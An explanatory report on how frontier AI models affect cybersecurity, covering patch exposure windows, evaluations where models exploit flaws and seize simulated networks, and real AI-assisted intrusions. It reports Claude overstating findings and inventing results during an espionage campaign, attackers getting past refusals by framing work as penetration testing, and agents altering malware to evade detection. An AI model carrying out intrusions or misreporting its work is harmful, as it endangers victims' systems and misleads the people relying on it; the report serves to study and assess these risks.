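A finished patch still has to reach users. Developers sometimes fix a flaw in the main copy of a program but forget to fix the versions people run. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) notes that these gaps, once very hard to find, are now very easy to spot, presumably for attackers as well. Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) reported that Canonical, which publishes the Ubuntu version of Linux, moved to a two-week cycle for routine updates because AI was finding so many bugs.

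The organisations that install patches are struggling with the volume too. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its July update, and Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to install patches. In November a string of outages, including at Microsoft and the US Federal Aviation Administration, suggested that hurried patching was breaking systems. That gives IT departments a good reason to test each patch before installing it, which takes time.

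### The exposure window

How much the delay matters depends on when a working exploit appears. Count from the day the fix becomes public. If an organisation installs the fix after P days and an exploit exists after E days, then

exposure window = P − E, or zero if the patch comes first.

Suppose exploits used to appear after 5 days and now appear after 1. An organisation that patches in 30 days is now exposed for 29 days instead of 25, and one that patches in 4 days is exposed for 3 days instead of none.

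The slow organisation gains more days of exposure, but it was already exposed for most of the month. The fast one was fully protected before, and would now have to patch within a day to be fully protected again. Once exploits take only a day, making them faster adds at most one more day of exposure for either organisation, so nearly all further change would have to come from P.

E is negative for a flaw that attackers use before a fix exists. With Czarniak's average of seven days before the patch, the slow organisation would be exposed for 37 days. Installing patches faster cannot shorten the first seven of those days.

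Attackers used to need weeks to build an exploit for a known vulnerability. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant in which 16 of 25 vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft patched the flaw it used. A patch shows an attacker where the flaw was, but using that information to build an exploit took rare expertise.

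Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, gave six models 18 recent security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part that runs programs embedded in web pages. Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the flaws and wrote working exploits for eight. The first exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. Opus 4.8 triggered 11 flaws and exploited two. On 21 Windows patches, for which the models had no source code, Mythos Preview triggered 18 flaws and used eight to take full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000 each. Opus 4.8 triggered 15 and exploited none.

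Patches can take weeks to reach users. The Firefox fixes had been visible in the public source code for a median of 19 days before users could get a release containing them. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for updating an organisation's computers automatically, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of devices and forces a restart on day 11. A computer that restarted on day 11 was never exposed when exploits took a month to arrive, but it is exposed for more than ten days when they arrive within a day. Both schedules are fast by industry standards, and many organisations take weeks or months.

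These were laboratory tests, and Mythos Preview failed on more than half the patches in each set. The researchers tested the JavaScript engine separately from the rest of Firefox, so an attacker would still have had to escape the browser's sandbox. The Windows flaws were useful only to someone who could already run programs on the machine. A real attacker also has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

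Still, attackers began exploiting Copy Fail quickly, which fits the laboratory results. Hive Security (2026) cites Verizon's 2026 breach report, in which exploiting vulnerabilities was the most common way attackers got in, at 31% of breaches. That figure does not separate attacks that used AI from those that did not. UK officials had still not seen a matching rise in exploitation by November, possibly because criminals already had more unpatched systems than they had time to attack.

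Faster exploits also weaken embargoes. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises an argument by Anil Madhavapeddy that AI agents can build an exploit from public clues about a flaw. Open-source developers usually work in public, so the fix can be a clue, and their users may be exposed to attack well before the official announcement.

### Are the flaws finite?

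Mozilla draws the optimistic conclusion from this that a program has a finite number of defects and defenders are at last getting the means to find them all. It argues that attackers have had the advantage because they need only one flaw and can spend months of expert effort searching for it, while defenders cannot search everywhere that thoroughly. If AI makes every flaw easy to find, those months of effort no longer give attackers an advantage. Mozilla adds that Mythos Preview found no flaw in Firefox that an elite human could not have found. Mozilla expects this to continue because people designed the browser in parts that people can understand.

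A thorough search would also hurt attackers who keep secret stocks of flaws. RUSI's commentary cites RAND research that found zero-day exploits remained useful for an average of 6.9 years after someone privately discovered them. Few would last that long if defenders kept scanning the same code with capable models.

Evidence from curl is mixed on whether vulnerabilities are running out. Stenberg wrote in May that new bugs were slowly becoming harder to find, and Mythos Preview reported no problems in the parts of curl that people had examined most. Yet the project had published 188 vulnerabilities in its entire history by then, and it confirmed 81 in 2026 alone by mid-November. Stenberg sees no end to the reports. Many involve strange combinations of settings that no real user would choose, and there are practically infinite such combinations. Serious flaws have stayed rare, though, so flaws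 worth an attacker's time may run out long before the reports do. When curl's developers announced a high-severity flaw for October, they had published only two others since 2021.

New code is a bigger problem for the argument, because even a finite stock of flaws never reaches zero while people keep adding to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program contains 1,000 unknown flaws, that its developers find and fix half of the existing flaws each year, and that new code then adds 100. The total falls to 600 after one year and 400 after two, and eventually settles at 200. If new code adds 300 flaws a year instead, the total settles at 600.

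AI may well increase that second number. *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026), from the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, warns that AI coding tools increase security debt, the security problems that developers have put off fixing. Mozilla adds, in a footnote to its own argument, that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand, and that flaws might then multiply as fast as anyone could find them.

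The same models can check new code before anybody releases it. Some Glasswing partners already do this, and Mozilla plans to scan each change to Firefox as it arrives. Curl has AI reviewers as well as human ones, and Stenberg says they improve the code but bugs still get through. Xiao and colleagues suggest preventing whole classes of flaw by rewriting critical parts in languages that rule out common memory errors. By Stenberg's count, that would have prevented about 14 of curl's 81 vulnerabilities.

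Even a complete list of flaws would do little to protect machines that nobody can update. Xiao and colleagues mention industrial control systems, medical devices and internet-connected gadgets, many of which depend on the manufacturer for updates or can be switched off only at fixed times. In *There's a libcurl.dll in my system32*, Stenberg (2026) describes a large US power company that found an outdated copy of curl's library on its Windows computers and asked the curl team to upgrade it. The team could not, because another application had installed its own version, and only that application's maker could safely replace it. If such a maker has gone out of business, the exposure window lasts as long as the machine stays in use, and attackers can learn of another way in from every newly published fix.

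## What tests on simulated networks show

A model that can exploit a flaw in Firefox may still be unable to break into a company, because one exploit rarely gives an attacker more than a foothold on one machine. Testing this on a real company would be dangerous and, without permission, illegal, so evaluators build simulated networks for models to attack.

### From puzzles to networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked what models can do in cyberattacks since 2023. It started by questioning chatbots, then moved on to capture-the-flag puzzles, which are easy to mark because the model either recovers the hidden text or does not. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 96 tasks at four levels. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst, while the hardest normally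 require ten years' experience.

These puzzles were informative as long as models failed many of them. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at that level, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Solve rates rose on other puzzle sets too. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) cites an increase from 6% to over 75% within twenty months. Some of the agents in that paper's tests also looked up published solutions, which makes a high score harder to trust.

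When two models both score near 100% on a test, the test cannot show which is better. The security company Irregular tested two models on individual network-attack tasks, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success rates of 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. But on AISI's hardest simulated network, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none.

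Small differences in how reliably a model completes each step can greatly change its chance of finishing a long attack. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack has 32 steps and a model gets one try at each. A model that succeeds 95% of the time at each step would finish the attack in 19% of runs, and one that succeeds 99% would finish in 72%. Real agents can try again, so their success depends a lot on whether they notice and correct their mistakes. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put tasks in order or recover from their own errors.

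### How a cyber range works

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people or models can practise attacks. In a test, a model gets an objective and a computer with ordinary security-testing tools, and it usually starts with some access to the network. It then works as an agent, without human help, and software runs the commands it writes.

A model solves the range when it meets the objective, such as copying data from a protected database or gaining administrator rights over part of the network. Designers can divide the route into steps and give credit for partial progress. A model's actions vary between runs, so evaluators repeat the test and report how many runs succeeded, and often the average number of steps completed. They need to reset the network between runs. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model build on the progress a different model had made against the same target,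 which saved time and money.

Evaluators give each run a budget, usually set in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on its older ranges. It calculated that a run of that length cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, at the developers' advertised prices. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit, so a failed run may only mean that the budget was too small.

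### The Last Ones

AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a small company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The attacker must steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a route of 32 steps in nine milestones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed an average of 16 steps. In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of its 10 runs and averaging 22 steps across all 10. Since the three complete runs account for 96 steps, the other seven must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview did better mainly because it sometimes got past the point where other models stalled.

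Within weeks, GPT-5.5 also finished in 3 of 10 runs, and a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10. With so few runs, the difference could easily be luck. The newer version made a clearer advance on Cooling Tower, a range that involves industrial control systems, completing it in 3 of 10 runs when the earlier version never had. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* warns that capability can jump in this way without the release of a new model.

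The Last Ones was an easy target in some respects, because it had no defenders and little defensive software, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges, and on 1 December 2026 it published results from the hardest so far, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute took five months to design, build and secure it, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The network had stronger controls than The Last Ones, including encrypted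 or signed internal traffic, a separate workstation for administrators and automatic malware protection.

The designers also did not deliberately leave a way in. Designers who plant a route know that a solution exists, and they tend to use weaknesses people already know how to exploit. Without a planted route, a failure is hard to interpret because there may be nothing to find, but a success is much stronger evidence of ability.

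Three OpenAI models tried to gain administrator control of the research part of the network. They had no login details for it and no internet access.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated equipment fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. AISI said that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

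The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The model's median run took nearly three times as long and cost more than three times as much, but headlines used the figures from the fastest run. Some reports also compared the five hours with the five months spent building the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it. The comparison doesn't show how long a human attacker would have taken.

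GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, but its true success rate could be lower than 100%. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would get the same result about one time in 20. The difference between 78% and 100% hardly matters, though, to an attacker who pays $168 per attempt.

AISI said the models did "original and experimental security research", forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. No model had done this in AISI's earlier ranges. Defenders can prepare for a known technique by closing the weakness it relies on, but they have less information to work from when an attacker devises a new one.

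OpenAI's top risk level for cybersecurity is "Critical". A model can reach it by devising and carrying out a novel attack on a hardened target (one configured to be difficult to attack) when given only a general goal. AISI said its findings supported OpenAI's decision to put both Astra models at this level. The NCSC responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

### What the simulation left out

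AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) cautions that the institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. The results therefore show what the models can do when nothing makes them refuse, which is relevant to an attacker who bypasses the safeguards or steals the model. They provide little evidence of what a member of the public could do with the released version.

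A mistake in setting up the range gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login details, but in effect they started with a foothold in the network, so Zero Energy mostly tested whether they could take over a network from the inside. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, an agent working alone, with a different model, failed to get from the outer zone into the internal network. AISI plans to test the two situations separately in the next version of the range, with one starting point outside the network and one inside.

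Some evidence from elsewhere suggests that a model can break in from outside. The American consulting firm Booz Allen scored 18 models on network attacks. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that Mythos came first with 80, followed by Grok-4.5 with 49 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 46. On the harder test, without any stolen login, Mythos got in and took control of the network, and every other model failed. But the ranking was fragile, because low-scoring models may do much better with different software around them.

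Zero Energy also lacked some normal protections. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, notes that a set of Windows security features, including one that protects login credentials, was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The machines' latest software updates were from before September 2026, although GPT-6.2 Astra was tested in mid-November. That delay is less artificial than it sounds, because many organisations install updates slowly.

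The network was small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the old, half-forgotten systems that companies accumulate. It is unclear whether this helped or hindered the models. They had less to search, but also had nobody to trick into revealing a password and fewer neglected machines to exploit.

The test's most important omission was a security team. Zero Energy had automatic protection, but no human or AI to investigate alerts and respond, so the test cannot show whether the models would have avoided detection, kept their access or gone on to do damage. The median run took more than 15 hours, which would give a team plenty of time to notice something. Irregular's tests suggest that stealth is a relative weakness. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from GPT-5.6 Sol's 85%, but 52% on tasks that involved evading detection, almost the same as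 Sol's 51%.

Despite all this, AISI says the result should be read as "a floor, not a ceiling". Better supporting software, a larger budget or a skilled person steering the agent could each have improved the models' performance. The result does set a minimum for the models' abilities, but not for how well they would do against a real company, because the simulation removed obstacles as well as opportunities. It is reasonable to conclude that a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, without safeguards, could take over a fairly well-built Windows network from the inside if nobody was watching. It is still unknown whether it could do so at a company with a competent security team.

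Irregular's findings are another reason to be careful. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. AISI tested a different kind of target, so the two results don't contradict each other. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* explains that FrontierCyber, Irregular's main test, uses current, off-the-shelf systems with their normal defences in place. Zero Energy was a whole network, which gave the models more places to look for a mistake, and some of its defences were off.

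### Tests with active defenders

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran an AI attacker against simulated networks, then repeated some of the attacks with AI agents defending the same networks. Depending on the network, the attacker's success rate was between 41% and 100% without a defender and between 0% and 55% with one. In a military exercise, the attacker took over all 16 machines when unopposed and none when opposed. On a simulated business network, the defender was less effective but still slowed the attacker by a factor of three and reduced the number of machines lost by 45%.

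The defending agents achieved this improvement partly by catching the intruder and partly by hardening the machines, which left the attacker fewer weaknesses to exploit. In one arrangement a single agent had full control over every machine in the network, which many companies would hesitate to allow. It can also go badly wrong. A smaller model defending the business network detected the attacker ten times faster than a frontier model did, but it failed to change stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

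The researchers, who work for two security companies, argue that ranges with AI defenders will remain challenging as models improve, because the same advances help both sides. That may be true in a simulation, where a defender can change any setting without interrupting anyone's work. The study also dates from April 2026, before the Astra models.

In *AgentCyberRange*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested six AI systems on 15 real web applications and on eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines. Some of the networks had defensive software and honeypots, decoys that reveal intruders who touch them. The best system, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, completed 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the tasks that involved spreading through a network. With more specific hints, its scores rose to 33.0% and 46.3%, so a large part of the difficulty was finding where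 to attack.

The agents altered their attacks to get past some of the defences, but they also triggered honeypots and left other warning signs. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs. The two tests used different tasks and budgets, so their scores are not directly comparable, but completing one range does not make a model a reliable attacker everywhere.

Sperisen and colleagues object more broadly that tests measuring only attacks leave out whatever defenders gain from the same models. Results from simulated networks indicate how strong an attacker might be, but they are much less informative about whether attackers or defenders will have the advantage.

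### How fast capability is growing

AISI estimates the pace of progress from its single tasks, using each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that the model can complete 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, which implies that it nearly triples in a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which implies almost sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than even the faster trend predicted.

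The estimate has weaknesses. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest. Just six tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. But the 4.7-month figure does not depend on any one model, since leaving one out gives a result between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks in general, using data from the research non-profit METR.

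A more serious problem is that the tasks have become too easy. Mythos Preview solved the six longest on every attempt. AISI can still calculate time horizons only because it limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of the budget for The Last Ones. Without the limit, the newest models succeed too often for the calculation to work. The published time horizons therefore understate what the models can do with a realistic budget.

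AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the Zero Energy range "to hold for a lot longer", but the Astra models solved it the first time they tried. According to Thesis9, AISI has repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026 and sees no sign that the acceleration is slowing.

The gap between open-weight models and the best closed models has narrowed. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI cautions that this does not predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If the same gap held for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, an open-weight model of similar ability would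 appear between March and June 2027. Anyone who could afford to run that model could remove its safeguards, and the absence of safeguards is what makes the Zero Energy result look artificial today.

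## Attacks in which AI has been used

Nobody sees a real attack as completely as evaluators see one on a cyber range, where they can record everything the attacker does. An AI developer can read what a customer asked its model to do, but may not know what happened on the victim's network. The victim can see the intrusion, but often can't tell whether a model carried it out. Most published cases come from either the developer or the victim.

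### The espionage campaign of September 2025

The best-known case is the source of the 80–90% automation figure in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code for espionage. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, calls the group GTG-1002 and describes it as sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Over ten days, it banned the accounts it had identified, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

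The human operators chose the targets and lied about the purpose of the work. Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote and tested exploits, tried stolen login details, moved through networks and sorted the stolen data by its likely intelligence value, working on several targets at once. The operators still had to approve the important steps, such as exploiting a weakness or deciding which data to take.

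Anthropic estimated the 80–90% figure, which covers "tactical" work, from the pace and volume of activity. In one example from its report, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes on review and approval. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting data from a database, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes. If the operator's shortest times went with Claude's shortest times, and the longest with the longest, people did about 3–5% of the work in these examples, measured in hours. But they made the decisions on which the rest of the work depended, and it is unclear whether the estimate includes the labour of building the system that ran the agents. The figure is better evidence of how much routine work the group avoided than of how well the attack would have gone without people.

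The group also had to check Claude's results, because the model often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported login details that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Yu and colleagues later found the same problem among penetration testers.

If "a handful" means three to five, the group got into 10–17% of its targets. The true rate could be higher, because the company interrupted the campaign and counted only the intrusions it could confirm.

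Outsiders could check little of the report, which names no victims and includes none of the technical traces, such as network addresses, that would let other companies look for the same attackers in their own records. It also gives no grounds for linking the group to the Chinese state. AI CERTs, a certification company, notes that some researchers urged caution because so little had been independently validated, which is a fair criticism. In the report's favour, parts of it are unflattering to Anthropic, whose safeguards failed to stop the campaign at the start and whose model invented results. It also describes no great technical feat, since the group relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source security tools. Other investigators have since described attackers who work in much the same way, which makes the account more believable but does not confirm its details.

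### What developers have reported since

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company says that these are its most notable cases and not typical misuse. Five of them involved intrusions:

| Attacker | Targets | AI's part | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Worked at every stage, under human direction | Email from at least eight organisations; over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government body |
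| Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Companies including a technology provider, an airline and an energy company | Did nearly all the work in one theft | Over a terabyte of data from the technology provider; data belonging to about 200 customers of another company |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Searched for zero-days and gathered intelligence, partly unattended | Student and citizen records; more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month |
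| One French-speaking hacktivist | European political parties, media and think tanks | Helped to develop an exploit and reviewed findings | About 140,000 records, including people's political opinions |
| Russian-speaking criminal | Hotel-booking and financial platforms, then about 30 AI companies | Looked for weaknesses and exploited them, partly unsupervised | About 26 gigabytes from one victim; failed to reach an unreleased Claude model |

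In 2025, the company described largely autonomous attacks as something a well-resourced state group had achieved. By September 2026, it reported such attacks by every class of attacker it had investigated. According to CyberScoop's summary of the report, AI had removed the skill advantage that state-sponsored hackers once had over lone criminals.

The cases support a weaker claim, that AI probably helps attackers do more of what they could already do. One of the two students had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive security, and ShinyHunters was already known for large data thefts. The hacktivist is better evidence that AI gives attackers new abilities, because one person working alone used a previously undocumented flaw to get into at least four websites. But this person had also built a custom scanning program, so was probably not a beginner.

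The evidence on speed is stronger. According to Anthropic, one of the suspected ShinyHunters breaches took only hours from first access to bulk theft. In another, the attacker went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. The Russian group used AI to save time rewriting its malicious software. When a security product recognised the software, agents automatically altered it until the product no longer did. Defenders could previously slow such a group down by publishing a way to recognise its software, because somebody then had to rewrite it.

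The attackers in these cases all used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Anthropic found no attacks that used its stronger Fable and Mythos models, which have additional safeguards. The cases are therefore a poor guide to what an attacker could do with the best models available in late 2026.

This report is easier to check than the one on GTG-1002 because it includes technical traces for several of the groups. In July, Microsoft had described the method the Russian group used to steal data from hotel guests, which helps to confirm the theft but not how much of the work AI did. Anthropic is also not the only AI developer to report serious misuse. In May, Google reported a zero-day that hackers had found and exploited with AI.

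Anthropic also analysed a larger sample of 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, highlights that 67.3% of them, or about 560, had used AI to write malicious software. This doesn't mean that they successfully attacked anyone with it. The sample also includes only people who were caught, and someone who asks a model for malicious software may be easier to catch than someone who asks it to summarise a company's website.

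### The European Commission and the FBI's alert

The attack on the European Commission, the EU's executive, is unusual because the victim has said that AI was involved. The Commission detected the first signs on 22 October 2026 but did not disclose the attack until 19 November, after the news outlet Politico had reported it. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier then called it an "AI-generated cyber campaign". This was the first cyberattack using an AI tool that the EU had reported, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026). Regnier did not say who was responsible.

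The attack reportedly disrupted personnel systems for more than ten days, affecting payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). The Commission had taken several services offline as a precaution, so some of the disruption may have come from its response. Regnier said investigators knew of no ransom demand and had found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff broadly.

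Four days later, the Commission said the attackers had taken personal data, including names and email addresses, from users of its EU Academy website. ABC News' *European Commission warns EU Academy users of data leak after AI-driven cyberattack* (2026) reports that the number of people affected was still unknown and Regnier would not say whether the campaign was under control. The site is for people outside the EU institutions, so the leak does not contradict the earlier statement about staff.

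The public accounts do not show how much of the work AI did and how much people did. Politico reported that CERT-EU, which oversees the EU institutions' digital security, had found that the attackers used ARTEX, a publicly available AI tool made for authorised security testing. In a blog post on 4 November, CERT-EU had called it "highly likely" that someone had used the tool in activity affecting the organisations CERT-EU protects, but it did not confirm an attack on the Commission.

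The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) issued an alert about the same tool on 13 November. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), various attackers had been using it since at least August against organisations in sectors including finance, government, healthcare and energy. Attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. Another attack on customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service gave the attackers access to more than 2,250 downstream customer environments. In some intrusions, attackers went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours, though these were presumably among the fastest.

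The FBI says that Artex lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks on many targets at once, but experienced hackers use it too. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that Microsoft attributed the ConnectWise attack to hackers backed by the Chinese state. Amazon found groups with links to China using the tool to steal access to AI models. The groups then used the stolen access to run the AI that searched for more, so the victims paid the attackers' largest running cost.

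The tool needs a separate AI model to run it, and the attackers mostly chose Chinese ones. The FBI found that DeepSeek's inexpensive Flash models dominated, partly because they showed no sign of refusing when an attacker described the work as penetration testing. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, a model from the same family got stuck when it worked alone. But an attacker who tries hundreds of organisations can tolerate many such failures, so cheap models may be doing more damage than their test results suggest.

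Researchers had found more than 1,600 installations of the tool exposed to the internet by early November, and the FBI thought the total was probably much higher. The number of installations is not the number of attackers, because legitimate testers can also use the tool and one attacker can run several copies. The developer withdrew the tool in October after reports of abuse, but other people had already copied it.

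On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) extended the warning to other tools and to campaigns against government and law enforcement. "Super intelligence" in the title means artificial intelligence, not a superhuman AI. A Trump administration executive order directs the agency to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. Skinner adds that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure.

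### A "marked rise" in familiar attacks

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a similar pattern in a blog post of 24 November, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. The agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, with organisations in several sectors reporting incidents (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It said that AI agents worked faster than human attackers without them, searched more thoroughly, learned at once from their failures and were cheap to run. Some attacks caused downtime, and others gave the attackers a foothold for further activity (Faisal, 2026, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*).

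None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. The agency said that organisations could have prevented nearly everything it had seen by following established good practice. CISA took the same view in an alert on 30 November. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports that CISA said the AI tools had increased the speed and scale of attacks but had not changed attackers' techniques or the vulnerabilities they targeted. *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (Euronews, 2026) reports a similar judgement from the EU.

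Google's and Anthropic's reports of zero-days probably differ from the agencies' accounts because developers publish their most striking cases, while the agencies describe most of what victims report to them. An attacker has little reason to use a zero-day against an organisation that hasn't fixed an old flaw.

The NCSC also said that the activity was noisy and so easy to detect, though it warned that future tools might emphasise stealth more. The noise is consistent with GPT-6 Astra's weak stealth scores in Irregular's tests. However, agencies mostly hear about attacks that somebody has noticed, so quiet ones would be missing from their evidence. The FBI also points out that the attacks can trigger alerts and still succeed before anyone has organised a response. For example, if an intruder needs three hours, an alert at 2 a.m. may be of little use to a company whose security staff start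 work at 9 a.m.

On 22 September, two months before the NCSC's post, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. The two reports do not really conflict, because Martin's article appeared near the start of the period that the NCSC later described. They also made different comparisons: Martin compared attacks in general with the enormous growth in patches, while the NCSC compared AI-assisted attacks with their own earlier level.

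In an invented example, a country suffers 1,000 attacks a month, 10 of which involve AI. If the 10 become 50, AI-assisted attacks rise fivefold. Total attacks rise by 4% if none of the extra 40 would have happened without AI, and not at all if the same criminals would otherwise have carried them out by hand. A marked rise in AI-assisted attacks is therefore compatible with British officials' statement earlier in November that they had not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws being found.

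### Why AI-assisted attacks are hard to count

Much AI use leaves no trace that a victim could find. If a criminal asks a chatbot to write a phishing email and then sends it by hand, the email looks like any other. AI agents are somewhat easier to spot. The FBI tells investigators to look for very fast decisions and for failed requests that the attacker quickly modifies and sends again. Ordinary scripts are also fast, so an investigator who relies on speed alone may mistake a scripted attack for one that used AI. Sometimes the tool's name appears in the traffic, but an attacker can change it.

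Developers have better evidence, but each can see only how its own models are used, and may not know who is using them. The hacktivist in Anthropic's report worked for a month entirely through access stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the activity appeared to come from those customers. If an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no developer can see how it is used.

People can also blame AI too readily. The November outages at Microsoft and elsewhere came within days of the FBI's alert. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reports that no evidence emerged linking them to the tool in the alert, and officials traced several to technical problems.

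Even with complete records, investigators would have to decide what to count. A group that used a model to translate one message and a group that let AI agents run most of an intrusion have both carried out AI-assisted attacks. A single total that included both would be a poor measure of the danger, and it could rise simply because criminals, like other people, are using chatbots more for routine tasks.

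Real attacks also lack a comparison case. RAND could measure uplift because some of its participants worked without AI, but nobody knows what the people behind a real attack would have achieved without it. The Commission disclosed two other breaches in January and March 2026, before the tool used in October was released, so attackers could evidently get into some of its systems without that tool. Anthropic tries to judge uplift by the speed, scale and depth of an operation, but this depends on its investigators' view of what the attackers could have done without AI. The judgement is most convincing where one or two people did more in a few days than they could plausibly have done by hand.

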